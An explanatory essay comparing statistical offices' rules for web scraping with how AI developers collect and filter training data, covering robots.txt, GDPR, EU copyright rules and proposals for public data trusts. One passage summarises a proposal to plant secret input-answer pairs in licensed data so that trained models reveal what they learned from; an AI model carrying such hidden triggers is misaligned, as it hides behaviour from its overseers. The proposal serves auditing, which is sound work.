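# Statistical offices' rules for web data as a model for AI developers

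## How statistical offices and AI developers collect data from the web

A national statistical office is the public body that produces a country's official statistics, such as its inflation rate, unemployment rate and population count. Examples are Insee in France, Statistics Netherlands and the United Kingdom's Office for National Statistics (ONS). Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, publishes comparable figures for the whole bloc. Eurostat and the member states' statistical authorities form the European Statistical System. These agencies used to get nearly all their data from questionnaires, household interviews and prices collected in shops. Many now also copy data from websites under published rules.

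Like statistical offices, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, use web scraping, the automated collection of content from websites. They do it on a much larger scale and in order to build a product. The program that collects the content is called a crawler. By convention, a crawler identifies itself to each site with a short text called the user-agent string and checks a file called robots.txt, in which the site's owner states which crawlers may visit which pages. The file can't block a crawler, so compliance is up to whoever runs it. In *Web scraping meets survey design* (2018), ten Bosch, Windmeijer and colleagues, who work at Statistics Netherlands, include both practices in the "netiquette" they describe for scraping there.

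### Why surveys stopped being enough

Fewer people answer surveys than used to. The UK's Labour Force Survey, the source of the country's unemployment rate, had a response rate of 36.2% in early 2020 and 16.7% in early 2024. The rate had recovered to 33.4% by early 2026, according to *Annex A*, a compilation by the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR). ONS gives a lower rate for that last quarter, 25.1% for Great Britain, when it leaves out households for which it filled in the answers itself (imputed cases).

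Because response had fallen so low, ONS suspended its labour market publications based on the survey between October 2023 and February 2024, and they then lost their status as accredited official statistics. Response recovered partly because of higher spending. Economics Observatory's *Labour market statistics* lists extra interviewers and an increase in the reward for a completed interview from £10 to £50. The same article reports that response to the main US labour market survey fell from over 90% in 2010 to below 70% now. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report from Roundtable on Survey Methodology* describes the decline as worldwide and especially sharp in the UK. The reasons for it are less clear. *The Evolution and Interpretation of "Statistical Purposes"* (2026) interprets the US decline as a possible sign of waning trust, but acknowledges that trust in statistical agencies is hard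 to measure directly.

Cost and burden would push agencies the same way even if everybody answered. Each questionnaire takes up a respondent's time and costs money to send out, chase and process. One remedy is administrative data, which are records an organisation keeps for its own purposes and an agency later reuses for statistics. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025) describes a case in which the sales that firms declare for tax replace their answers to a turnover survey. The two amounts can differ because firms report the first for tax and statisticians designed the second for the survey. The paper therefore uses a model to predict the statistical figure from the tax figure, then runs validation checks on the result.

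Shop tills are another such source. ONS's *Supermarket scanner data bring step change in measurement of inflation* (2026) announced that till records would be included in the UK's inflation figures from March 2026. Daily Research News' *ONS Confirms New Inflation Stats Approach, from March* (2026) reports that price collectors had recorded about 25,000 prices a month on mobile devices in shops, whereas the tills supply some 300 million.

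### Prices, job advertisements and business registers

Online prices were the first big use of scraping in official statistics. Statistics Netherlands began in 2009 with the daily prices of unmanned petrol stations. By 2018 it ran about 20 scrapers, mostly on clothing shops, that collected around half a million prices a day, according to ten Bosch and colleagues. The petrol scraper worked, but the office soon found a leasing company that tracked fuel prices at every brand and took its data instead. The office also scraped property sites for two years, then switched to a feed from one of the sites' owners. Google once built a price index from web offers but never put it into production. Ten Bosch and colleagues suspect that the difficulty was the method, since Google had plenty of prices.

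French hotel prices show the whole route from website to published figure. Insee's surveyors used to supply all the data: they recorded the price of one night for two people, with breakfast, always for the same day. SSPHub's *Consumer price indices for hotel overnight stays* (2021), a project page from French official statisticians, describes what replaced part of this:

1. A program copies room prices from an online booking platform.
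2. Statisticians clean the raw data, because two listings may describe the same feature in different words.
3. They sort the offers into homogeneous classes and build the index from these. A conventional index re-prices one fixed basket of items every month, which is awkward when particular offers appear and vanish.
4. They compare the result with the index already in print.

Since 2026, half of the hotel index has come from field data and half from the platform. The index feeds into accommodation services, which belong to a group that makes up about 31% of the consumer price index. Prices for accommodation services were 7.3% higher in July 2026 than a year earlier (Insee, *In July 2026, consumer prices rose by 2.1% year on year*, 2026), and the rise for October was 7.2% (Hürriyet Daily News, *French inflation rises to 3.4 percent in October*). Scraped hotel prices account for only part of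 either figure, and the published inflation rate does not identify individual hotels, platforms or rooms.

Job advertisements take more processing, because the useful information is in free text. Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training, began building a system to collect them in the mid-2010s, and Eurostat now runs it as part of its Web Intelligence Hub. According to Eurostat's page *WIH – OJA Data*, before any collection, a labour market expert for each country lists its job portals and ranks them by measures such as popularity, stability and coverage. Only the top ones go into the system, which then collects data in three ways. "Scraping", which Eurostat uses in a narrow sense, pulls specific fields out of well-structured pages. "Crawling" downloads whole pages, which brings in more irrelevant material. Direct access to a portal's database gives the best data but needs a formal agreement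 with the operator.

After that, software removes pages that are not advertisements, flags duplicates and merges information about the same vacancy from several portals. It then assigns each advertisement an occupation, a place and a set of skills. Statisticians check the output and maintain a "gold standard" against which they evaluate the classification. Cedefop analysed about 134 million advertisements from 2021 to 2024. Cedefop and Eurostat's *Delivering evidence from online job advertisements* (2025) describes a trial in which a large language model took about three seconds to give the occupation code for each job title. At that rate, processing 134 million advertisements one at a time would take nearly thirteen years. The two bodies instead had a model compute a numerical representation of each advertisement and each occupation once, and then compared the stored numbers.

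Eurostat still labels the resulting figures experimental. Some vacancies never appear online, and the use of job portals differs from country to country.

The third use starts from the agency's business register, the master list of firms from which it draws survey samples. The register often lacks a firm's web address, so staff query a search engine with the firm's name, contact details or tax number and pick the best match. They then extract facts from the site, such as what the firm does and whether it sells online. Ten Bosch, in *From web to data*, calls this selective scraping and contrasts it with bulk scraping, which means collecting large amounts of data first and working out afterwards what they refer to. With selective scraping, the agency knows which firm each page belongs to, so it can work out how accurate the result is. Bulk scraping may be the only option when there is no list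 to start from.

### The legal footing

The rules share a common basis in the UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics. According to UN Statistics Division's *The Basis of Official Statistics*, the Conference of European Statisticians wrote the principles in 1991, as Central European countries were leaving central planning and needed people to trust their statistics again. The UN Statistical Commission adopted them for the world in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. The fifth of the ten principles allows agencies to use any type of source, choosing with regard to "quality, timeliness, costs and the burden on respondents". The sixth requires agencies to keep data about individual people or firms strictly confidential and to use them only for statistical purposes, which means describing groups and never deciding anything about an identifiable person.

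The UN's principles for official statistics do not bind a government the way a statute does. The UN Statistics Division's *Supplementing the United Nations Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2019) was still proposing criteria for deciding when a country had failed to comply.

Regulation (EC) 223/2009 is binding law throughout the European Union. It sets up the European Statistical System, requires its members to work independently and impartially, and restricts confidential data collected for European statistics to statistical purposes unless the person or firm concerned agrees to another use. A 2024 amendment allows agencies to request data held by private companies.

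The European Statistics Code of Practice covers the daily running of statistical offices. It dates from 2005, and its current version, from 2017, has 16 principles on institutions, working processes and published output. These include a clear mandate to collect data and a limit on the burden placed on respondents. Review teams periodically visit each national office and publish an assessment of how well it follows the code.

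National law often treats till data and web data differently. Since 2019, an Austrian regulation has required the large supermarket chains to deliver till data and has specified which variables, for which period and how often. For web scraping, Statistics Austria's *Use of scanner data and webscraping in price statistics* refers to Eurostat's guidelines, under which agencies should collect web content openly and burden site owners as little as possible. Agencies that scrape must also comply with ordinary database, copyright and privacy law.

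### How a developer builds a training corpus

A training corpus is all the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Frontier developers describe theirs only in outline. The middle steps are easier to see in an open corpus that researchers at the AI company Hugging Face built and documented in *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024).

**Crawling.** FineWeb starts from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of the web that anyone may download. Each 2025 crawl holds roughly two to three billion pages. Large developers also run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

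**Buying and licensing.** AI developers also buy or license material that is not on the open web or not free to use. In May 2025 the New York Times agreed to license its articles to Amazon, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year. According to a US judge's June 2025 ruling in a copyright case against Anthropic, the company bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, and also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

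**Filtering.** Software strips out menus and page code, drops pages from blocklisted addresses and keeps only text in the languages the developer wants. Further rules remove text that looks like spam or gibberish. The first round of filtering left Penedo and colleagues with about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

**Removing duplicates.** The web contains a lot of repeated text. FineWeb's builders break each document into overlapping runs of five words and treat two documents as near-copies if they share enough runs. Comparing every pair directly would take far too long, so they use a technique called MinHash, which gives each run a pseudo-random number and keeps only the lowest one in each document. The chance that two documents have the same lowest number equals the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in both together. Repeating this with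 different numbering schemes produces a short list of numbers for each document, and comparing two lists gives a good estimate of the overlap. Removing near-copies cut the corpus to about 20 trillion tokens, and a last round of filters left 15 trillion.

**Pretraining.** The model reads the corpus and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that comes next. Formally, it lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports a corpus of 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Meta's April 2025 model card for Llama 4 gives about 40 trillion for one model, Scout. If a job advertisement averages 300 words, the 134 million in the European analysis contain about 40 billion words, while FineWeb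 contains about 11 trillion.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further on example answers written by people, human judgements of which answers are better, and conversations with users. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) lists public web data, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data the company generated itself. Meta's card for Llama 4 lists public posts on Facebook and Instagram and people's exchanges with its AI assistant. Some of the data therefore comes from the developer's own customers, who provide it while using its products.

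### Differences that matter later

| | Statistical offices | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Statistics law gives the agency the task and, for some sources, the power to demand data | No law assigns the task; developers rely on general law, licences and users' terms |
| Purpose | A defined statistic about a group | A general-purpose model with many later uses |
| Number of sites | One booking platform, a ranked list of job portals, or the sites of firms in a register | Up to millions of sites |
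| What is released | Aggregate figures and their methods | The model, or paid access to it; rarely the corpus |
| Who can inspect | For job advertisements: statistical authorities, and approved researchers who can query the records but not download them | Mostly the developer's own staff, and sometimes a court; anyone, where the corpus is open |

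## Four views on whether AI developers can copy the agencies' practices

Nobody seems to have argued at length for or against AI developers working the way statistical offices do. Statisticians mostly write about statistics, and people who want to govern training data tend to look to central banks or financial supervisors for a model. This section distinguishes four positions. Two are held openly, by researchers who want a public authority over training data and by developers and trade associations that defend broad collection. The other two are that the agencies' procedures would carry over unchanged and that they can't fit a company at all. Both have to be inferred from what statisticians, lawyers and regulators have written about related subjects.

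### The procedures carry over

The case for copying the agencies' practices starts from the similarity of the work. An agency that collects job advertisements copies other people's pages in bulk and cleans them with software, as a developer does. Although the web is big and messy, European statisticians first rank the job portals and test the software against their "gold standard". The Dutch netiquette includes telling websites who is scraping them. None of these practices requires statutory power. A scraper can identify itself in a user-agent string, which is a line of text, and a developer's engineers need some record of sources anyway to run a crawler. Large datasets can be documented too, since FineWeb's builders described their filtering for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

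Some official statisticians think their principles can apply beyond their own agencies. Rahman (2025), in *The Future of National Statistical Organisations*, sets out the conclusions of a group of twenty people from twelve organisations. The group wants agencies to ensure that statistics comply with the agencies' principles, whoever produces them, and it counts private companies among the possible providers of data. The recommendation covers statistics, though, not training corpora. A working group of the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development finds, in considerations on AI posted by the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, that many of its data governance principles apply throughout an AI system's life, including to training data. Those principles cover data in general and have no special link to official statistics.

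Agencies also have experience of using machine learning without taking its output on trust. Allorant and Smith (2026), in *Algorithm-assisted inference and the future of official statistics*, show how a model that nobody can fully inspect may still feed a defensible figure. The estimate of a total has two parts:

total ≈ Σ *m*(*xᵢ*) over the whole population + Σ *dᵢ* (*yᵢ* − *m*(*xᵢ*)) over a random sample

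Here *m*(*xᵢ*) is the model's prediction for unit *i*, *yᵢ* is the true value that staff establish for each sampled unit, and *dᵢ* is the number of units that sampled unit *i* represents. Suppose a register lists 10,000 firms and a model predicts from their websites that 3,000 of them sell online. Staff check 100 firms drawn at random and find two more online sellers than the model predicted for those firms. Each sampled firm represents 100, so the correction adds 200 and the estimate becomes 3,200. The correction works even if the model is opaque, provided the random sample is large enough.

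Allorant and Smith think agencies still need to develop documentation of training data, transparency about what the algorithms do, validation, measures of uncertainty, and reproducibility. In their view, an agency that buys a pre-trained model should expect the supplier to provide basic documentation of the training data, ideally as a term of the contract. If enough agencies did this, developers would adopt some of the agencies' practices because their customers expected it, even if they never decided to imitate the agencies.

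The formula also shows why the method is hard to transfer in full. It requires a random sample from a list of the whole population, and nobody has a list of everything a general-purpose model ought to learn from.

### They carry over only with an authority that can inspect and refuse

A company can adopt all of these procedures and drop them months later if a competitor's model overtakes its own. Statistical offices have less freedom. In the EU, a regulation binds them and review teams publish assessments of their work. In the UK, the labour market figures lost their accredited status after survey response collapsed. People who want an outside authority over training data therefore care less about how good a company's rules are than about who can inspect the corpus and reject it.

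Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) make a detailed proposal of this kind in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*. They write that "ethical guidelines are no substitute for addressing the structural factors" that concentrate power in private companies. They propose a national data trust, a legal body whose trustees manage data on the public's behalf and report regularly to the legislature. The trust would scrape the web itself, keep the collection up to date, and record its reasons for every significant decision about what to leave out. Where a site forbids scraping, the trust would work with the platform to let users opt in. Commercial developers would license the data for a share of their revenue, and the trust could attach conditions such as audits. Some of the money could go to people whose work the models draw on, for instance as grants to artists.

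The hard part is making sure that licensees use nothing else. Chan and colleagues think a ban on scraping is infeasible, partly because researchers and archivists scrape too. They propose a series of checks on developers who have signed up:

1. **Training on the trust's data.** Before handing the data over, the trust plants secret pairs of inputs and answers in them, so that a model trained on the data gives the planted answer to the planted input. The pairs have to be hard to find, take effect after a single pass through the data, and leave the model's performance more or less intact. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether any method manages all of this.
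2. **Training on nothing else.** The developer saves snapshots of the model during training, with a record of which data it used between them. The trust picks some snapshots, repeats the training from each one to the next, and compares the results. Repeating all of it would cost as much as the original training. In 2023 no rule for choosing a subset came with a formal guarantee against cheating.
3. **Selling the same model.** A cloud company can compare a digital fingerprint of the model that the trust checked with that of the model the developer wants to run. If the developer uses its own hardware, and nobody else holds the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the trust can do very little.

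Chan and colleagues worry that developers would lobby or corrupt the authority's trustees, and that a government might press the trust to release private data for an intelligence service's model or to suppress awkward facts. They point to central banks as public bodies with the right sort of independence. Text written by models also threatens the plan, because a developer that can generate good training data has less need of a licence. Anthropic already lists data it generated itself among the sources for its models.

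The OECD's *National statistical offices as emerging trusted intermediaries in data governance* (2025) describes statistical offices as "uniquely positioned", because of their mandates and the public's trust, to act as intermediaries between those who hold data and those who want to use them. Many of the 16 offices it examined have moved beyond their traditional work and now help public administrations, researchers and, in some cases, private actors to share data, including through secure environments for researchers. The OECD connects this work to the responsible development of AI, but warns that offices need oversight, trust and more resources to succeed. According to another OECD report, some countries are widening the remit of their statistical offices in this way, while others are setting up new institutions. An advocate of outside control could cite the 2025 paper as evidence that public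 bodies with suitable practices already exist, although helping people to share data is very different from licensing every commercial training run.

Other proposals would control what developers do with data and leave the collecting to them. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024), the philosopher Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Ruschemeier start from the rule in EU privacy law that whoever collects personal data must do so for a stated purpose. They would extend it to models. In one version, people could train, use or pass on a model only for the purposes for which its training data were collected. In the other, the model's purpose would have to be compatible with the original purpose of the data. They give the example of psychiatric patients who volunteer recordings of their speech so that researchers can build a model to detect depression. If an insurer or a recruitment company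 gets hold of the model, it can use it against the same kind of people who helped to build it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want public control over the purposes for which anyone may reuse a model.

*Smart Data Portfolios* (Yalta and Yalta, 2026) instead borrows from financial supervision, where a regulator limits how much risk an institution may take and leaves it to choose its own strategy. For training data, the regulator would decide which categories firms may use, set upper or lower bounds on each category's share, and cap the overall risk. The firm would then choose the shares, *w*, that maximise performance, *R*(*w*), while keeping risk, *G*(*w*), at or below the cap. The risk term covers unfair results, privacy, poorly documented sources and instability when conditions change. The scheme depends on regulators being able to measure *G* credibly. The paper applies it to telecommunications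 services, where the kinds of data are fairly few and well defined. A scrape of the whole web would be much harder to divide into categories.

### They rest on conditions a developer does not meet

Statistical offices attribute people's trust in them to things a company cannot adopt by editing its policies. *A cross-national view on NSOs and data stewardship in times of crisis* (2021), by Statistics Netherlands and Statistics Canada, argues that statistical offices can take a leading role in looking after a country's data, partly because of their "special mandate". Rahman and colleagues trace the agencies' advantage to legislation and codes of practice, and contrast agencies that act for the public good with data providers who may have commercial or partisan aims. Statistical offices want others to follow their principles, but these explanations are reasons to doubt that the principles would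 work for those others.

The following argument is a synthesis. A statistical office is allowed to request a lot of data because it can use them only in limited ways. Parliament gives it the task, the law forbids it to use the records against anyone, and it publishes the results as tables. Rahman and colleagues describe a social contract in which people supply data and receive information that society needs. They add that this exchange is already harder to see when agencies get data from third parties instead of asking people directly. An AI developer has no public task, wants to sell the result, and releases a model that strangers can question about anything. On this view, a developer's notices and ethics committees would resemble an agency's but lack the restrictions that make them meaningful.

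European privacy law draws a similar line. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats later use for statistical purposes as compatible with the data's original purpose, provided there are safeguards. The data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2024), reviews the other legal grounds for training AI on personal data, several of which are narrow. Consent is a poor basis when the processing is too complex for people to understand what they are agreeing to. A contract covers only the processing that the service needs. For example, a company may train a voice generator on a customer's voice if the customer ordered one, but it probably may not use the recordings to improve its underlying model.

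The GDPR treats scientific research favourably, and the term is broad enough to include privately funded work, but LfDI Baden-Württemberg does not accept that all AI training counts as research. To qualify as research, the training must use a method that others can trace, and using the finished system requires its own legal ground. Developers whose training does not qualify can turn to "legitimate interests", a flexible ground under which an organisation weighs its own interests against those of the people concerned. Public bodies cannot use this ground for their official tasks, so statistical offices and AI developers often start from different legal grounds even when they copy the same page.

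The requirement to have a specific purpose for using data causes AI developers the most trouble. TechRepublic reports a concern at the charity Privacy International that models like OpenAI's GPT series process personal data without a specific reason, which would make it hard to test whether the processing is justified. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier write that purpose limitation is "often impossible to enforce" because of the way powerful models now work, although they conclude that the law should change. ITPro's *GDPR in the age of AI raises a “data dilemma” for enterprises* reports that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, speaking as head of the EU's data protection supervisor, told members of the European Parliament that data protection principles were under attack and that purpose limitation especially was likely to be questioned.

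Regulators differ on whether a model is comparable to a published aggregate. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, HmbBfDI (2024), argued in a discussion paper that language models store no personal data, so merely storing one is not processing under the GDPR. If so, a model would be more like an inflation rate than like the records behind it. A few months later the EDPB (2024), the board of the EU's national data protection authorities, gave an opinion after the Irish authority asked when a model counts as anonymous. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the test is that the chance of extracting a person's data from the model, or of obtaining them through queries, has to be "insignificant for any data subject". The board expects a thorough evaluation before anyone concludes that a model passes, so a developer would have to justify the comparison with a published aggregate for each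 model.

Those who think the procedures carry over can reply that a few of them, such as naming a crawler, need no mandate. Opponents could answer that a site owner who sees a national statistical office's name knows roughly what will happen to the data, but would not know this from an AI company's name.

### Developers should not copy them

Developers and their associations hold this view openly, although they are answering privacy regulators and copyright owners, not statistical offices. They argue partly from necessity. OpenAI told a House of Lords committee in December 2023 that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material, and that a corpus limited to old works in the public domain would not meet people's needs. The same reasoning can be used against choosing sources in advance, as the agencies do. An agency can pick its websites because it knows which figure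 it wants, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no such target and cannot say before training which pages will matter. Researchers have also found that performance improves fairly predictably as models, data and computing power grow together. Ten Bosch allows for bulk scraping in statistics too, when there is no list to start from.

Developers have had some success in court. In June 2025, the judge in the copyright case against Anthropic held that training on books the company had bought was fair use, the US exception that permits some copying without permission. He did not extend this to pirated copies, and Anthropic settled the claims over those. Days after the ruling, another judge ruled for Meta in a similar case, but wrote that training on protected works without permission would often be unlawful. In Germany, a consumer organisation tried to stop Meta from using adults'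 public Facebook and Instagram posts to train AI. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne rejected the request in summary proceedings in May 2025, accepting that Meta had a legitimate aim and no equally effective but less intrusive way to achieve it.

The legal position also varies with the material. *Rethinking AI data from scraping to sustainable and ethical data sharing*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of a dataset of news articles whose owners can opt out of AI training under EU law. The general claim that broad collection is lawful is therefore too simple, whichever side makes it.

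BVDW (2025), the German digital industry's association, told the federal data protection commissioner that language models are mathematical systems that abstract statistical patterns from training data, not databases from which anyone can call up personal data. It asks regulators to start from realistic risks rather than abstract worst cases. According to a commentator quoted by TechRepublic, AI advocates go further and treat the innovation and social good that AI brings as the legitimate interest the GDPR requires, while opponents think this leaves out risks such as discrimination and disinformation.

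Developers add that some of the duties people want to impose on them are not technically possible. After training, it is extremely difficult to tell which documents produced a given answer, and removing one person's influence from a model is an unsolved research problem. Retraining without the data would be very expensive. These claims may well be true, but if nobody can remove data after training, the checks that agencies make before collecting it look more useful to developers.

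The last part concerns secrecy. Developers compete partly through their choice and mixture of training data, and a detailed account would show rivals what worked. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over a law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data, arguing that it would force the company to give up trade secrets. Even Chan and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to reveal their training records, so their proposed data trust would check the records in-house or hand them to third parties under a legal duty of secrecy. Statistical offices have no comparable reason to hide their methods because they don't compete for customers.

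### Where the views part on the facts

Much of the disagreement is about values, such as how much weight to give innovation against people's control over their data. The rest turns on questions that evidence can help to settle:

- Do companies that run AI crawlers identify them and obey what site owners ask, and what would it cost them to do so?
- Can anyone hold a general-purpose model to purposes named before training, or does a limit on use only work when the product is a statistic?
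- How does an organisation show that it needs the data it wants? Statistics Canada had to answer this in public, and developers say that they need nearly everything.
- Do ethics committees change or stop projects that the organisation in charge wants to go ahead with?
- Is it possible to measure the quality of web data without a target population, meaning a defined set of people, firms or other units that the data are supposed to describe?
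- How much of its training material can a model reproduce, and would the methods that protect individuals in published tables help?
- How detailed can a public training-data summary, the account of training content that EU law now requires, become before it gives competitors something they could use?

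## Telling website owners and obeying their rules

*Web content retrieval guidelines* (Reis, Giannakouris and Wirthmann, 2022) sets out how Eurostat and the national statistical offices should treat the owners of the websites they scrape. The offices were already following most of these practices. *How should web scraping be organised for official statistics?*, a 2017 ONS conference paper by Swier, gives much the same advice. At that time the offices had no agreed legal position. Scraping might breach a site owner's database rights, or statistics law might authorise it, and most projects followed their own lawyers' advice. The 2022 guidelines gave the whole European Statistical System one procedure, which each office may adjust to national law.

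### The European procedure

An office that follows the guidelines goes through these steps:

1. It checks that the data fall within its legal mandate. It may use them only for statistical purposes.
2. It stays open to alternatives. The owner may prefer to send files, to name the hours when visits do least harm, or to offer an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program requests data from another.
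3. It identifies itself. The user-agent string names the office and links to a page with the purpose of the scraping, the content collected, the contact details of the team, and other ways to supply the data.
4. It gives notice. For occasional or small-scale scraping, a general statement on the office's own website is enough. If the office will regularly take a substantial amount of data, or expects to put a significant load on the server, it writes to the owner. The letter or email covers the purpose and scope, how to recognise the crawler, whom to contact and how else the owner could share the data.
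5. It waits. If the owner has not reacted within a specified time, the office takes the silence as no objection and begins.
6. It limits the load by pausing between requests, visiting at quiet hours and skipping images and style sheets that it doesn't need.
7. Where it has no explicit agreement with the owner, it obeys robots.txt, follows links only as far as the quality of the statistics requires, and complies with the site's terms and conditions "insofar as it is feasible to check those terms".

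Offices must inform website owners and give them a chance to object, but they don't have to ask permission. An owner who never opens the letter is therefore treated the same as one who reads it and doesn't object. The guidelines set no length for the waiting period and no threshold for a "substantial" amount of data, so each office decides both.

Step 3 has an exception. An office may retrieve content anonymously in "very specific cases", such as quality control or an audit. This is probably because a shop that recognises the price collectors' crawler could show it different prices, though Reis and colleagues don't state this. They also don't say who in the office decides which cases qualify.

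The guidelines also cover companies that scrape on an office's behalf. The commitment is weaker for data an outside firm has already collected, where the office "will seek to ensure" that the firm met the same principles.

### Canada and Finland

On its *Web scraping* page, Statistics Canada promises to notify the companies concerned, and sets no minimum size or load for doing so. It will use an API where it can, scrape at off-peak hours, and coordinate its programmes so that two teams don't collect the same data twice. It will not scrape personal information, resell what it collects or use it commercially, or collect data it won't use in a statistical output. The page does not mention robots.txt. The promises apply only to scraping, so they would not have covered the bank customers' records that the agency sought directly from banks in 2018.

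A developer could copy the Canadian rules on notice and off-peak hours. The ban on personal information would be far harder to follow, because a general crawl of the web picks up names, biographies and forum posts on almost every topic. The ban on commercial use would prevent the developer from selling its product.

Statistics Finland (2019) has the most detailed rules of the three. Before any scraping, the office makes a formal decision and enters the data in its register of data collections. Any site owner can forbid scraping by contacting the office, which keeps a list of those who have. Staff first check a site's terms. The office goes ahead if the terms don't mention scraping or if they clearly forbid only commercial scraping. If the terms are unclear, it may ask the owner, and it may scrape if the owner doesn't answer within a reasonable time.

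In Finland, the statistical office may treat an owner's silence as consent when a site's terms are ambiguous. If the site's robots.txt forbids scraping, however, the office needs the owner's written permission before it starts. The stricter rule seems sensible, since the owner has already objected to scraping.

Statistics Finland also applies its rules to data it buys. The supplier must prove that it scraped within the sites' terms, or that it has agreements with the owners who prohibit scraping. It must also have respected robots.txt and identified itself openly. The office generally won't buy a finished dataset that contains personal data. Instead, it commissions the scraping under a contract that covers how the supplier handles those data. If the office's own crawler picks up personal data by accident, the office must destroy or anonymise them without delay.

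### What developers have promised

The large developers name their crawlers, and most use several. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a study of how young software companies set up robots.txt, groups the crawlers by the purpose each company documents: building a search index, fetching a page at a user's request, or collecting training material. A website owner can therefore disallow OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, and still have the site appear in ChatGPT's search results.

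Google instead collects pages with its ordinary crawlers, and an owner who doesn't want them used for AI adds the name Google-Extended to robots.txt, although no crawler has that name. According to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026), the entry controls whether Google may use the pages to train its Gemini models and to ground answers in some Gemini products. Grounding means looking up web pages while composing an answer. The entry has no effect on AI Overviews or AI Mode, the AI-generated answers in Google's search engine.

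The arrangement uses robots.txt for more than its original purpose. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google itself explained in an October 2026 video that the standard covers crawling, not what happens to the content afterwards. Statistical offices hardly face this problem, because they may use what they collect for only one purpose, so an owner who refuses the crawler also refuses that use.

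In the EU, developers also have a legal reason to read these files. The 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. The AI Act then requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting such reservations. A voluntary code of practice, which most of the largest American and European developers have signed, gives them a way to show that they comply. In its copyright chapter, the signatories commit to:

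- running crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, and obeying other machine-readable signals that standards bodies have adopted or that rights holders widely use
- leaving paywalls intact, and skipping sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale pirates
- publishing which crawlers they use and how these treat robots.txt, with a way for rights holders to receive updates automatically
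- naming a contact point and acting on complaints.

The third commitment does roughly the work of an agency's contact page. Nothing in the chapter corresponds to the individual letter.

Critics object to several parts of the chapter. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, argued that robots.txt is conceptually flawed as a way to reserve rights, and that developers should commit to obeying any standard that emerges later. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out that a developer could follow the third draft of the code and still break the law, because the draft asked only for "best efforts" on signals other than robots.txt, while the directive's duty is absolute. The final text dropped that phrase but still makes clear that following the code does not amount to complying with copyright law.

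What counts as a reservation is also unsettled. Morgan Lewis (2025) reported that a German court had read the rule as covering a statement in ordinary language. In December 2025 the European Commission was consulting on which protocols developers should recognise, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025).

The code's most serious gap is data that somebody else collected. Its commitments on crawling apply only when a signatory runs a crawler or has one run on its behalf. Open Future's *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI?* (2025) called this limitation, which was already in the third draft, a blind spot. General copyright law still applies to a purchased or downloaded dataset, but the code, unlike Statistics Finland, does not require the supplier to prove anything.

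### Whether crawlers obey

The best controlled evidence comes from *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025), which analysed about 3.9 million requests to 36 Duke University websites over 40 days in early 2025. On one busy site, the researchers put up three versions of robots.txt in turn, each stricter than the last, for two weeks each, and recorded how visitors' behaviour changed. On the other sites, where the files stayed the same, they recorded how often crawlers fetched them. The logs included 130 self-identified bots.

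Crawlers complied less as the rules got stricter. Those run by search-engine optimisation companies complied best, ordinary search-engine crawlers were among the worst, and AI data scrapers and assistants fell in between. Some categories, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked robots.txt. Kim and colleagues traced some of the apparent violations to impostors using a respectable crawler's name.

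These results are limited evidence about frontier developers. GPTBot made 1,225 visits over the whole period and Anthropic's ClaudeBot 684, compared with more than 121,000 by the search crawler YisouSpider. All the sites belonged to one university. The method also works only for crawlers that identify themselves, and just 405 of the more than 19,000 user-agent strings in the logs belonged to known bots. A company that scraped under a generic browser name would not be counted as a violator.

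Other research found better compliance among well-known AI crawlers. Kim and colleagues cite a small experiment in which seven AI crawlers visited a test site. Six obeyed robots.txt, as their operators had promised. The seventh, Bytespider, ignored the file, and its operator, ByteDance, had made no such promise. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) also cites research in which major AI crawlers generally complied.

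A more recent figure, on how often AI crawlers fetch robots.txt, can't show whether they obey it. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports data from the firm ScalePost, which tracked more than 50 publisher properties. Crawlers run by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests there in 30 days, and only 0.15% of them were for robots.txt. A crawler doesn't need to fetch the file before every page, because it can keep a copy, which the standard recommends renewing within a day. The 0.15% share is 1.5 million fetches, or an average of up to about 1,000 a day for each property, which is enough if each crawler keeps its copy for some hours.

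The clearest disputes are about programs that fetch a page at a user's request. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* that new data in August 2026 showed ChatGPT's fetcher reaching sites that had disallowed it. OpenAI does not treat this as a breach, and warns in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply because a person started the request. The argument has some force, since browsers don't check robots.txt either. But the site's owner sees an automated visit that they had forbidden, and the page's content ends up in an answer on someone else's service.

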